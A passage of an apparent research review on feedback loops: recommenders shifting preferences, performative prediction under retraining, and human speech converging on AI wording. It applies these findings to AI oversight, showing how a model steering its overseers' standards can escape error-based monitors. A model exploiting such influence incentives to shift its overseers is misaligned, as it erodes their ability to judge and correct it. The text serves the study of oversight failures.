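Someone who saw only the clicks might have concluded that people's tastes were converging. Approvals of an AI's work can mislead in the same way. If the assistant now writes only smooth letters, a team leader who approves them may seem to have come to prefer them. The clicks are also a poor test of new recommenders, because they favour those similar to the one in use when the clicks were recorded.

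*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose interests can change. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender shows a simulated user five items. Clicking an item changes the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it changes that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The paper says interests degenerate if they keep moving further from where they began.

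In the simulation, interests degenerated fastest under a system that always picked the items whose appeal grew quickest. They degenerated more slowly under a system that knew the user's current interests exactly, more slowly still under two that had to learn them from clicks, and slowest under random recommendations. Better knowledge of the user therefore made the problem worse. Even random recommendations eventually make interests extreme, because nothing in the simulation pulls them back towards their starting point. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

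### Forecasting how a recommender would change people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before a company releases a recommender system, how it would change people's preferences. The method estimates those preferences, compares them with a baseline, and penalises the system for shifting them.

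Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. It describes a user's preferences and an item's features as lists of numbers, u and x, and measures engagement by how well they match:

engagement = u · x

It also assumes a rule linking preferences to choices, under which users pick engaging items more often but not always. The researchers trained a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from that user's history, and the rule turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices.

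The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has used yet. The new recommender proposes items, the network predicts which the user would choose, and the researchers add the predicted choice to the user's history. Repeating this many times shows how the user's preferences would probably change.

A forecast of change doesn't reveal how much of it the recommender caused, since people also change for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimate how the same people's preferences would develop if they saw randomly chosen items. They call the result "natural preference shifts" and treat it as an approximation to having no recommender. They then take the items a user chose under the real recommender and score them twice:

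shift = engagement under the user's actual preferences − engagement under the preferences they would have had with random items

The shift is large if Bob now loves conspiracy videos but would have disliked them had he instead been shown random videos for a while. A second comparison is with the user's initial preferences.

The penalty builds both comparisons into training. Ordinary training rewards a system only for engagement under the user's current preferences. With the penalty, the reward for each chosen item is the sum of three scores, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if shown random items. Changing a user's preferences so that they enjoy an item raises only the first score.

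The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows total reward for systems trained to maximise reward over many steps:

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system was excellent by its users' changed standards but slightly worse than useless by their original ones. A company that measured only current satisfaction would have preferred this version. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but it was about 30 per cent, which many companies would be reluctant to give up.

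A system that looked only one step ahead also changed its users' preferences, though less. Without the penalty, it scored 5.71 when judged by their current preferences and 1.99 when judged by their initial ones.

The systems in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would probably have to train on the network's estimates of its users, to avoid experimenting on them with a manipulative system. A penalised system trained on these estimates did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The estimates were less reliable as a warning, because they put the unpenalised system's score by initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08, but they still ranked it below the penalised system.

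Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation to reward manipulation. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, so the system gained by moving people towards those preferences. The experiment is evidence that the method can detect and reduce manipulation, but it provides little information about how often real recommenders manipulate people.

Random items are also an imperfect baseline. If most posts on a platform are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too. And if a recommender has influenced people for years, their "initial" preferences include that influence.

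### Trials on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the platforms' ranking with a chronological feed. Neither change had a significant effect on political attitudes. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes a third trial, which removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. That change also left attitudes unchanged, but people knew less about the news afterward.

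Later trials on X found effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026) randomly assigned users to the platform's own algorithm or a chronological feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) used a browser extension to show people more or fewer posts that a language model had classified as antidemocratic or hostile to political opponents. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, most of them meant to reduce hostility between parties.

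| Trial | Change to the feed | People | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None measurable; effects of 0.12 s.d. or more ruled out |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | None significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. towards conservative positions |
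| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | About 3,800 | 7 weeks | None significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarisation down 0.03 s.d. |

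A standard deviation (s.d.) measures how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.12 s.d. would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Degrees are points on a scale of 0 to 100 for how warmly people feel towards the other party.

These effects are small, and some may not last. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in only three of the ten outcomes they planned to examine. Piccardi and colleagues note that their effects are as large as about three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties, but they measured these effects at the end of a single week. About 74 per cent of their participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

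The 2020 trial by Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations, so it was probably large enough to detect an effect like the one Stray and colleagues found. The results may differ because the 2020 trial demoted posts based on who had shared them, while most of the later rankings selected posts for their content.

Researchers also audit platforms such as YouTube with simulated viewers, automated accounts that watch videos according to a script, to see what the system recommends to a given kind of viewer. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of the YouTube and Google search algorithms that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see mainly content that fits their views. But a script has no opinions to change, so audits with simulated viewers can't measure how recommendations affect people's views.

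### Why the trials find less than the simulations

The simplest explanation is that the simulations exaggerate the effect. Their designers decided how easily simulated users change and, in some cases, left out anything that would change them back. Real people also have friends, jobs and other sources of information. For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up about 7 per cent of the feed, so even a large change in ranking altered only a small part of what they heard about politics.

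The trials could also have missed slow effects. Suppose a feed increased polarisation by a steady 0.005 s.d. a month. After three months the difference would be 0.015 s.d., slightly too small for even the largest of these studies to detect. After ten years at that rate, it would be 0.6 s.d. No trial has shown that such a steady effect exists, and it might well level off. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that short-term changes in a product generally don't shift survey measures of stable attitudes.

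Most participants had also used the platforms for years before the trials began. Turning off an algorithm measures its influence only if that influence then fades, and the trial on X suggests that it may not. People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, and kept seeing those accounts' posts even in a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse people's views. One weakness of this comparison is that the people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not capture effects built up over years, though they found no difference between new and long-time Facebook users.

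People's own choices can also counteract a change to the feed. When Facebook showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, they became more likely to react to the ones they did see. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, people who lost the algorithmic feed spent more time on sites such as TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. These responses make the trials less informative about the algorithm's effects, but they suggest that people are less passive than many simulated users.

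Finally, a trial that randomly assigns people to different feeds measures differences between groups, so it misses any effect of an algorithm that the groups share, much as comparing K20 with K4 missed the mass both had gained. If a ranking rewards angry posts, for example, people who want attention will write more of them, and those posts will reach both groups. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the 2020 experiments. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because writers would then have different incentives.

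These trials measured how feeds affected people, but none measured how a system retrained on those people's changed behaviour would then affect them.

### What carries over to conversational AI

The problem of interpreting feedback applies most directly to AI oversight. A thumbs-up, like a click, depends on what the system offered as well as on what the person wants. The trial on X also suggests that taking the AI away for a few weeks may not restore an overseer's old standard. If the team leader has adopted new templates and hired people who write smooth letters, the templates and the new staff will still be there.

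The effect sizes found for recommender systems don't apply to AI assistants. A recommender mostly selects from things other people have made, while an assistant writes its own answers, can respond to a person's objections and may act on their behalf. These abilities could make an assistant more influential, but it can also correct a mistaken belief that a feed would only have reinforced. People often ask assistants about matters on which they have no firm opinion, whereas the feed trials mainly measured political attitudes during or near election campaigns, when those attitudes may be especially hard to change.

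The neutral baseline is also harder to transfer to assistants. A platform can show people random posts for a month, but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless. An insurer could compare its team with people who use no assistant or an older version, but neither comparison is neutral in the sense Carroll and colleagues intended.

Recommenders usually give each person a different feed, while many people use the same language model. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a system that showed everyone the same list, ranked by popularity, made users' choices more alike across the whole population than personalised systems did. A shared model might similarly move all its users in one direction, leaving fewer people with a different standard. But many people can also examine the same model and compare what they find, and no single user's drift has much influence on its training.

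Assistants with memory are closer to recommenders because they can adapt to one person without retraining. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models an assistant that keeps updating its estimate of its user's values while shifting those values towards the estimate. In the model, people use the assistant more when its estimate matches their values, even if both the estimate and the values have become badly suited to the world. The paper calls this a "trust trap". A colleague with a different assistant, whose values would not have changed in the same way, might notice the problem.

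Personalised feeds can still be skewed in the same direction. On X, Democrats saw very different feeds from Republicans and independents, yet the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for the others. Personal assistants built on one model could likewise suit each user's tastes and still share a bias. No experiment seems to have compared how personalised and shared assistants change people's standards over time.

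## Retraining on data the model has influenced

None of the social media trials retrained a platform's system on the participants' subsequent behavior. Research on performative prediction studies this retraining step, mostly through mathematics and simulation. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data it will later be tested and trained on.

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic on a road can attract drivers and so turn out wrong. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would change the economy and invalidate themselves. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that forecasters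 can allow for a forecast's effect and still be right, provided outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. It describes the problem with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is a model's parameters and D(θ) is the data that people produce once that model is in use. In the insurance example, the model is the vendor's reward model and the data are the team leader's ratings, which change as the team leader reads the letters the reward model favours. A different reward model would have led to different ratings.

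Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. In the idealised version, each new model is the one with the smallest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(t+1) = the model with the smallest error on D(θ(t)).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model, deployed in its place, would have a smaller error on the resulting data.

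Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a slightly simplified version, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is

0.5 + μ + εθ,

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. A forecast of 50 per cent leaves the coin at 70 per cent heads. A model trained on those tosses forecasts 70 per cent, which raises the true chance to 75 per cent. The next model forecasts 75 per cent, which raises it to 76.25. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

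| | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model if forecasts had no influence | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Stable model | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast is too high, but it has the smallest error of the three because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who searched for the optimal model would have an influence incentive. Ordinary retraining involves no such search but still moves the coin from 70 to 76.7 per cent.

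### Why the model's errors give no warning

At the stable point the forecast is exactly right, and the error is lower than it would be if the model had no influence. Someone who monitored only the error would see it fall and then stay low. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data there do not contradict the model.

The same holds for the claims team. Suppose the reward model predicts that the team leader will give a smoothly written letter 8 out of 10, and the team leader does. The prediction error is zero, even if the team leader would have given the same letter a 3 two years earlier. A low error shows that the model matches people's current ratings, but not whether those ratings have changed over time.

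Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that developers can confirm that a model is stable using only the data from its own deployment. To confirm that it is optimal, they would also have to know how people would have responded to every other model. Similarly, an overseer who wants to know how much the model has changed people's behavior has to compare what people do now with what they would have done had they never encountered it.

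*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a company that trains models on experts' decisions, such as doctors' diagnoses. The experts see the current model's suggestions, and the company trains the next model to match what they decide. Each model is better than the last if the experts improve on the suggestions, and worse if the suggestions mislead them. Either way the models learn to match the experts, so a company that never checks the true diagnoses can't tell whether its models are improving or getting worse.

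The researchers tested this with a puzzle that has a known best answer, in which people choose which of 18 items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. They recruited 1,408 people and showed some of them suggestions from models of varying quality. People reached 89 per cent of the best possible value with the weakest model, whose suggestions reached 72 per cent, and just under 93 per cent with the strongest, whose suggestions reached 92 per cent. Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would settle at around 92 per cent, slightly above the 91 per cent that people reached without suggestions.

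This is encouraging, but the researchers did not test the feedback loop, because they trained their models on correct solutions instead of participants' answers, and each participant worked with one model. The puzzle screen also showed participants the total value of their own selection and of the model's suggestion, a fixed standard that people lack when they judge the fairness of a letter. Even so, some participants submitted a selection worth less than the one the model had suggested.

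### Whether retraining settles at all

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data shifts little enough when the model changes, and if the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. In the coin example, each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model.

Stronger or more abrupt influence can prevent this. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most a half, and 0 if it is higher. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Similar jumps occur in practice. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so the real chance changes abruptly at the cut-off.

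Farina and Perdomo show that developers can still achieve a form of stability by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable learning algorithm produces. No single model would have done better on the data that this mixture generated, however people respond. Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows how to find such mixtures with far fewer deployments. These methods spare developers from repeatedly retraining as their models change the data, but they also make it easier to reach the state in which the error figures look reassuring.

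### A signal the model cannot change

Most of the early theory assumed that a model's influence is weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies strong influence and finds that a small part of the outcome can determine where retraining ends up, if the model can't affect that part.

His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. But watch time also depends on the video's quality, which the prediction does not change. If f* is this stable signal, f(t) is the prediction in use and both effects are proportional, then

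average outcome = α f* + β f(t).

The numbers α and β give the strength of the stable signal and of the feedback. The next model minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δf², for large predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(f − average outcome) + 2δf = 0, and so

f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ).

The prediction stays the same from one round to the next only if it equals α f*/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from this value by β/(1 + δ). With α = 0.2, β = 0.9 and no penalty (δ = 0), the factor is 0.9, so about 12 per cent of the initial distance remains after 20 rounds. The starting model's influence therefore fades even though the feedback is more than four times as strong as the signal.

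If β is above 1, predictions without a penalty reinforce themselves and grow without limit. When the feedback is positive, any penalty δ greater than β − 1 prevents this. With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, for example, the factor is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the predictions settle at 0.4 times the stable signal. The penalty is a form of regularization, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback.

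The predictions settle at a multiple of the stable signal. Without a penalty, α = 0.2 and β = 0.9 give 0.2/0.1, or twice the signal. A video that deserves 10 minutes gets a prediction of 20, and one that deserves 5 gets 10, so the order is right even though the predicted times are wrong. Hardt also shows that a platform that needs only the order can recover it under positive feedback of any strength by rescaling its predictions after every round, unless it starts from exactly the opposite order. Even if clicks depend 90 per cent on ranking and 10 per cent on quality, repeated retraining with this rescaling eventually ranks by quality.

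An overseer also needs to know the level, because someone has to decide whether a letter is good enough to send. The order can also change if feedback differs between items, which Hardt allows. Without a penalty, each prediction then settles at the item's signal divided by 1 − β, where β is that item's feedback. Suppose a careful letter has a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.5, and a smooth letter has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.8, because people get used to smoothness more readily. The prediction for the careful letter settles at 0.6 and the one for the smooth letter at 1.0, although the stable signal favours the careful letter.

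Three successive models are enough to reveal the strength of the feedback in the simple case. The stable signal adds the same amount every round, so it cancels out when one subtracts each model from the next. What remains is

f(t+2) − f(t+1) = [β/(1 + δ)] × [f(t+1) − f(t)].

With α = 0.2, β = 0.9, δ = 0 and f* = 1, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2 and then 0.38. The ratio of the second change, 0.18, to the first, 0.2, is β. A developer can then calculate the stable part, 0.2, and the end point, 2, without waiting for retraining to bring the model there. This calculation would be very useful to an overseer if people's own standards could serve as the stable signal.

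### When the human signal moves too

Let people's standards be the signal, and let them shift towards the AI. On an invented scale, 0 is the claims team's original standard and 1 is a letter that leaves out every doubtful clause. The AI's position f and the human standard s change each round as follows:

f(t+1) = 0.2 s(t) + 0.8 f(t)

s(t+1) = 0.95 s(t) + 0.05 f(t)

The first line is Hardt's rule with α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and no penalty. The second says that people move a twentieth of the way towards the AI. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap shrinks by a quarter each round. If the AI starts at 1 and people at 0, the result is:

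| Round | AI | People | Gap | AI if people had stayed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The AI and people both settle at 0.2. The AI moves four times as far because it adapts four times as fast. If people had stayed at 0, the AI would have returned to their original standard. But the gap closes faster when both move, so a vendor who tracked only the agreement between the AI and its users would prefer the case in which the users' standard had slipped.

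Hardt's method, applied to the first three models (1, 0.8 and 0.65), gives changes of −0.2 and −0.15, a ratio of 0.75, and a stable point of 0.2. This correctly forecasts where the loop will end, but it is wrong as a measure of what people wanted before the AI influenced them, which was 0.

Someone with only the models could not tell whether the people's standard had moved, however many models there were. People whose standard had always been 0.2, working with an AI that followed f(t+1) = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 f(t), would produce the same sequence of models as the people whose standard moved. Hardt makes the general point that if the signal or the feedback varies over time, ratios of successive changes no longer isolate the feedback unless one knows something about that variation.

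Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow the target to move. They divide the data into a part that responds to the model and an outside part that may change for other reasons, such as new policies or the seasons. Retraining can follow a slowly moving target well, and it can handle stronger feedback in the responsive part when the outside part is large. But they assume that the model doesn't affect the outside part, whereas an AI does affect the standard of people who work with it every day. Retraining that tracks that standard closely will also track its drift.

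In the table the two sides move towards each other. They move in the same direction, which is co-drift in the strict sense, if something keeps pushing the AI. Suppose AI and people both start at 0, and the vendor adds 0.05 to the AI's position every round because shorter letters cost less to produce. If people stay at 0, the AI moves to 0.25 and stops there, where people's ratings offset the vendor's push. If people adapt as before, the gap levels off at 0.2, which is smaller than in the harmless case where they stay at 0, but both sides then keep moving up by 0.01 a round without limit.

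### Detecting a model's influence on its own data

Researchers can't tell from a record of successive models whether people have changed, so they have looked for tests that intervene in the feedback loop. Most software that monitors data streams for drift doesn't test whether the model caused it.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a detector for this purpose. For some or all incoming cases, it replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, giving one prediction to cases in one range and the opposite prediction to cases in another. It regularly swaps the two predictions. If a kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, and stops doing so after the swap, the prediction is probably causing the increase.

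They also tested two standard detectors on simulated data with self-fulfilling feedback. DDM raises an alarm when a model's errors increase. It failed in every scenario because, as in the coin example, the feedback did not increase the errors and sometimes reduced them. ADWIN monitors the data instead of the errors. It detected all but the weakest drift caused by the deployed model, but it can't distinguish that drift from change with an outside cause.

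CheckerBoard has demanding requirements of its own:

- Someone must be willing to give deliberately wrong predictions, which may be unacceptable in medicine or lending.
- The test has to run before the loop settles. Once the data stop changing, there is no drift left to detect.
- Both outcomes must be reasonably common. The method failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 per cent of transactions were fraudulent.

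The detector still raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs where no performative drift existed. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift to test it on, so they added artificial feedback to existing datasets.

A later method tests for influence before anyone deploys a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions to cases at random, as a clinical trial assigns treatments, and check whether outcomes differ. Random assignment matters because a real forecaster gives different predictions to different cases, whose outcomes would have differed anyway. In the simplest version, if the outcome occurs with probability p after one prediction and q after the other, each group needs about

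N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²]

cases. Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent takes about 190 cases per group. A difference between 50 and 51 per cent takes about 19,200. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations that are too close to separate with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Slow drift is likely to fall there, since each step is small.

The insurer could run a test like this by attaching high or low quality scores to letters at random and checking whether the team leader approves more of the letters with high scores. This would show whether a score influences the decision on that letter. It would not detect whether the team leader's standard has slipped over two years, because the team leader would judge both groups of letters by the slipped standard.

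Other work on monitoring also warns against relying on accuracy. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) compared several kinds of drift and found that no single measure identified them all. Changes in accuracy combined the effects of different shifts with those of the model's own adaptation. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compared six monitoring procedures in simulations and reported that what a team monitors affects the assumptions it must make and how soon it notices a problem.

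### How small a fixed component can be

In Hardt's equations, the stable signal can be arbitrarily weak, as long as it isn't zero and regularization or rescaling controls the feedback. He applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of fresh data from a fixed source and text from the previous model. Each round multiplies the remaining error by the share of model-written text. If a tenth of the data is fresh in each round, the error halves in about seven rounds.

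The error can still go to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If it halves each time, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, about 29 per cent of the error remains for ever. Much also depends on whether developers discard old model-written text. If they keep everything and a tenth of each new batch is fresh, the error still goes to zero in theory, but too slowly to be of much use to an overseer, because each halving eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as all the previous rounds combined.

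A small fixed component may also fail altogether if the loop amplifies differences instead of averaging them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which users pick their favourite among several outputs, developers train the next model on the picks, and users' preferences shift towards the new model's average output. If developers train only on the picks, an output with a large enough head start crowds out all the others, which Wei and colleagues call winner lock-in.

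If enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts. The sensitivity bound in the proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of each round's training data, even when users choose almost at random. Less may be enough in practice, but Hardt's result for arbitrarily weak signals doesn't apply to a loop in which every round of choices extends the leader's advantage.

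Even in a loop that only averages, the size of the fixed component determines how far the system can drift. In the earlier example, the vendor pushes the AI by 0.05 a round while people adapt to it, and the drift never ends. If the vendor reserves 5 per cent of the AI's training target for a reference that stays at 0, such as a frozen model or a written rule, and reduces the feedback from 0.8 to 0.75 to make room, both the AI and the people stop drifting at 1. If the reserved share is only 1 per cent, they stop at 5. In general, they stop at the push divided by the reserved share, so a small share prevents endless drift but still allows a lot of drift.

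The reference also has to be fixed. Suppose the 5 per cent comes from a panel of people who see little of the AI and adapt at a tenth of the team's speed. Because the panel follows the drift, the drift never stops and continues at about 0.003 a round, a third of its speed without the panel. The panel could still give warning, because the AI's distance from it grows to 0.67 while the AI's distance from the team levels off at 0.07. Someone would probably notice the larger gap if they asked the panel.

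## Convergence of human language toward AI-generated text

Even slight exposure to an AI makes a panel drift, and most people now read some AI-generated text. The best measurements of population-wide movement towards AI are of language, because researchers can count words in millions of texts and recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A word that AI models favour can become more common because AI writes more text, because AI edits what people write, or because people choose the word without help. Only the third, a change in unaided language, is drift in people. Suppose the insurance team's internal emails start to sound like the assistant's letters. If the staff paste in its drafts or ask it to polish their own, the emails are evidence only of how they use the tool. Their own language has changed if they also talk that way over lunch.

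### Text that AI wrote or edited

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language web pages from archive snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10 per cent of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The share in 2026 was about 10 per cent on .com sites and about 1 per cent on .edu and .gov sites. Em dashes were about twice as frequent as in 2023, and the use of words such as "delve", "interplay" and "testament" had more than doubled.

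These figures don't separate AI writing from AI editing. In its analysis, the Pew Research Center scored each page from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated, and counted every page scoring at least 0.2. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carried a publication date, so the figure of over a third may not hold for the whole web. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, probably by mistake.

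AI writing and AI editing affect the style of a text differently. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI-written texts use a wider range of words than human-written texts and use them more evenly. AI editing widened the range only slightly and made word use less even. Simple measures of style could distinguish AI-edited texts from AI-written ones, but were much worse at distinguishing AI-edited texts from human-written ones. Researchers studying written language may therefore mistake the effects of AI editing for a change in the writers themselves.

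Editing by AI can also make different people's writing more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. In one experiment, they had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the meaning hardly changed, but the variance in writing complexity generally fell, by 21 to 50 per cent. It rose, however, when one model corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The experiment measured what AI does to a text, so it doesn't show that people's own styles have narrowed by this much.

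In real Reddit stories, research abstracts and local news tracked from 2018 onwards, the variance fell after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been falling in abstracts. Growth in AI-written text predicted the later falls in stories and abstracts but not in news. These trends could reflect AI writing, AI editing or changes in how people themselves write.

AI editing also makes it harder to learn about authors from their texts. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's writing, then tested them on versions that AI had rewritten. The classifiers' average score fell by about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For political affiliation it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, while guessing would have scored 0.49. The errors were skewed in particular directions, such as classifying Republicans as Democrats. The classifiers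 were trained on unedited texts, and might do better if trained on edited ones. Still, if overseers polish their written comments with AI, the editing might hide real differences between the overseers, which could mislead an organisation that checks the comments for drift.

### Unscripted speech

Spontaneous speech is better evidence of drift than writing, because speakers can't paste in AI text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared episodes of 17 podcasts from before and after 2022, totaling 22.1 million words. As a group, 20 words associated with AI became significantly more common, while their synonyms did not. However, six of the 20 became rarer, including "crucial" and "realm". The paper leaves open whether AI caused the overall rise.

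A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, updated July 2026), addresses that question using 824,634 podcast episodes that seemed unscripted, selected from 1.4 million. Software first checked a ten-minute stretch of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges. A classifier then used the audio to identify spontaneous talk. It was trained on people's ratings of short samples, which were based on signs such as filler words, repetitions and hesitations, and it was about 90 per cent accurate on new samples. Some scripted talk probably got through, and some hosts may have prepared questions with an AI.

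To identify the words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit older human texts and compared the words before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models.

They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, using a weighted mixture of other words called a synthetic control. They considered only words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They also left out the words closest in meaning to "delve", because if people said "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer and make the rise in "delve" look too large. From the rest they took the 100 words whose popularity had changed most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release, and weighted them to track "delve" as closely as possible over that period. The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and the mixture after the release.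 If the mixture predicted that 2 per cent of episodes would contain "delve" and 2.88 per cent did, for example, the effect would be an increase of 44 per cent.

That is in fact the estimate for science and technology podcasts, with a 95 per cent interval from 22 to 63 per cent:

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve" in the last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
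| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

As a check, Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 comparison words as if it were the one ChatGPT favoured. None of them departed from its own mixture as sharply as "delve" did.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts than their controls predicted, 13 of them clearly so. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly. The typical peak was about 50 per cent above the control. Repeating the analysis with various false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT showed no comparable rise.

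The method assumes that ChatGPT did not change how often people used the comparison words, which nobody can guarantee. The speakers were also English-speaking podcast hosts and guests, who may have used AI earlier and more than most people. Even so, ChatGPT probably caused much of the rise, given its timing and its concentration among words ChatGPT uses especially often.

### Picking up a chatbot's words

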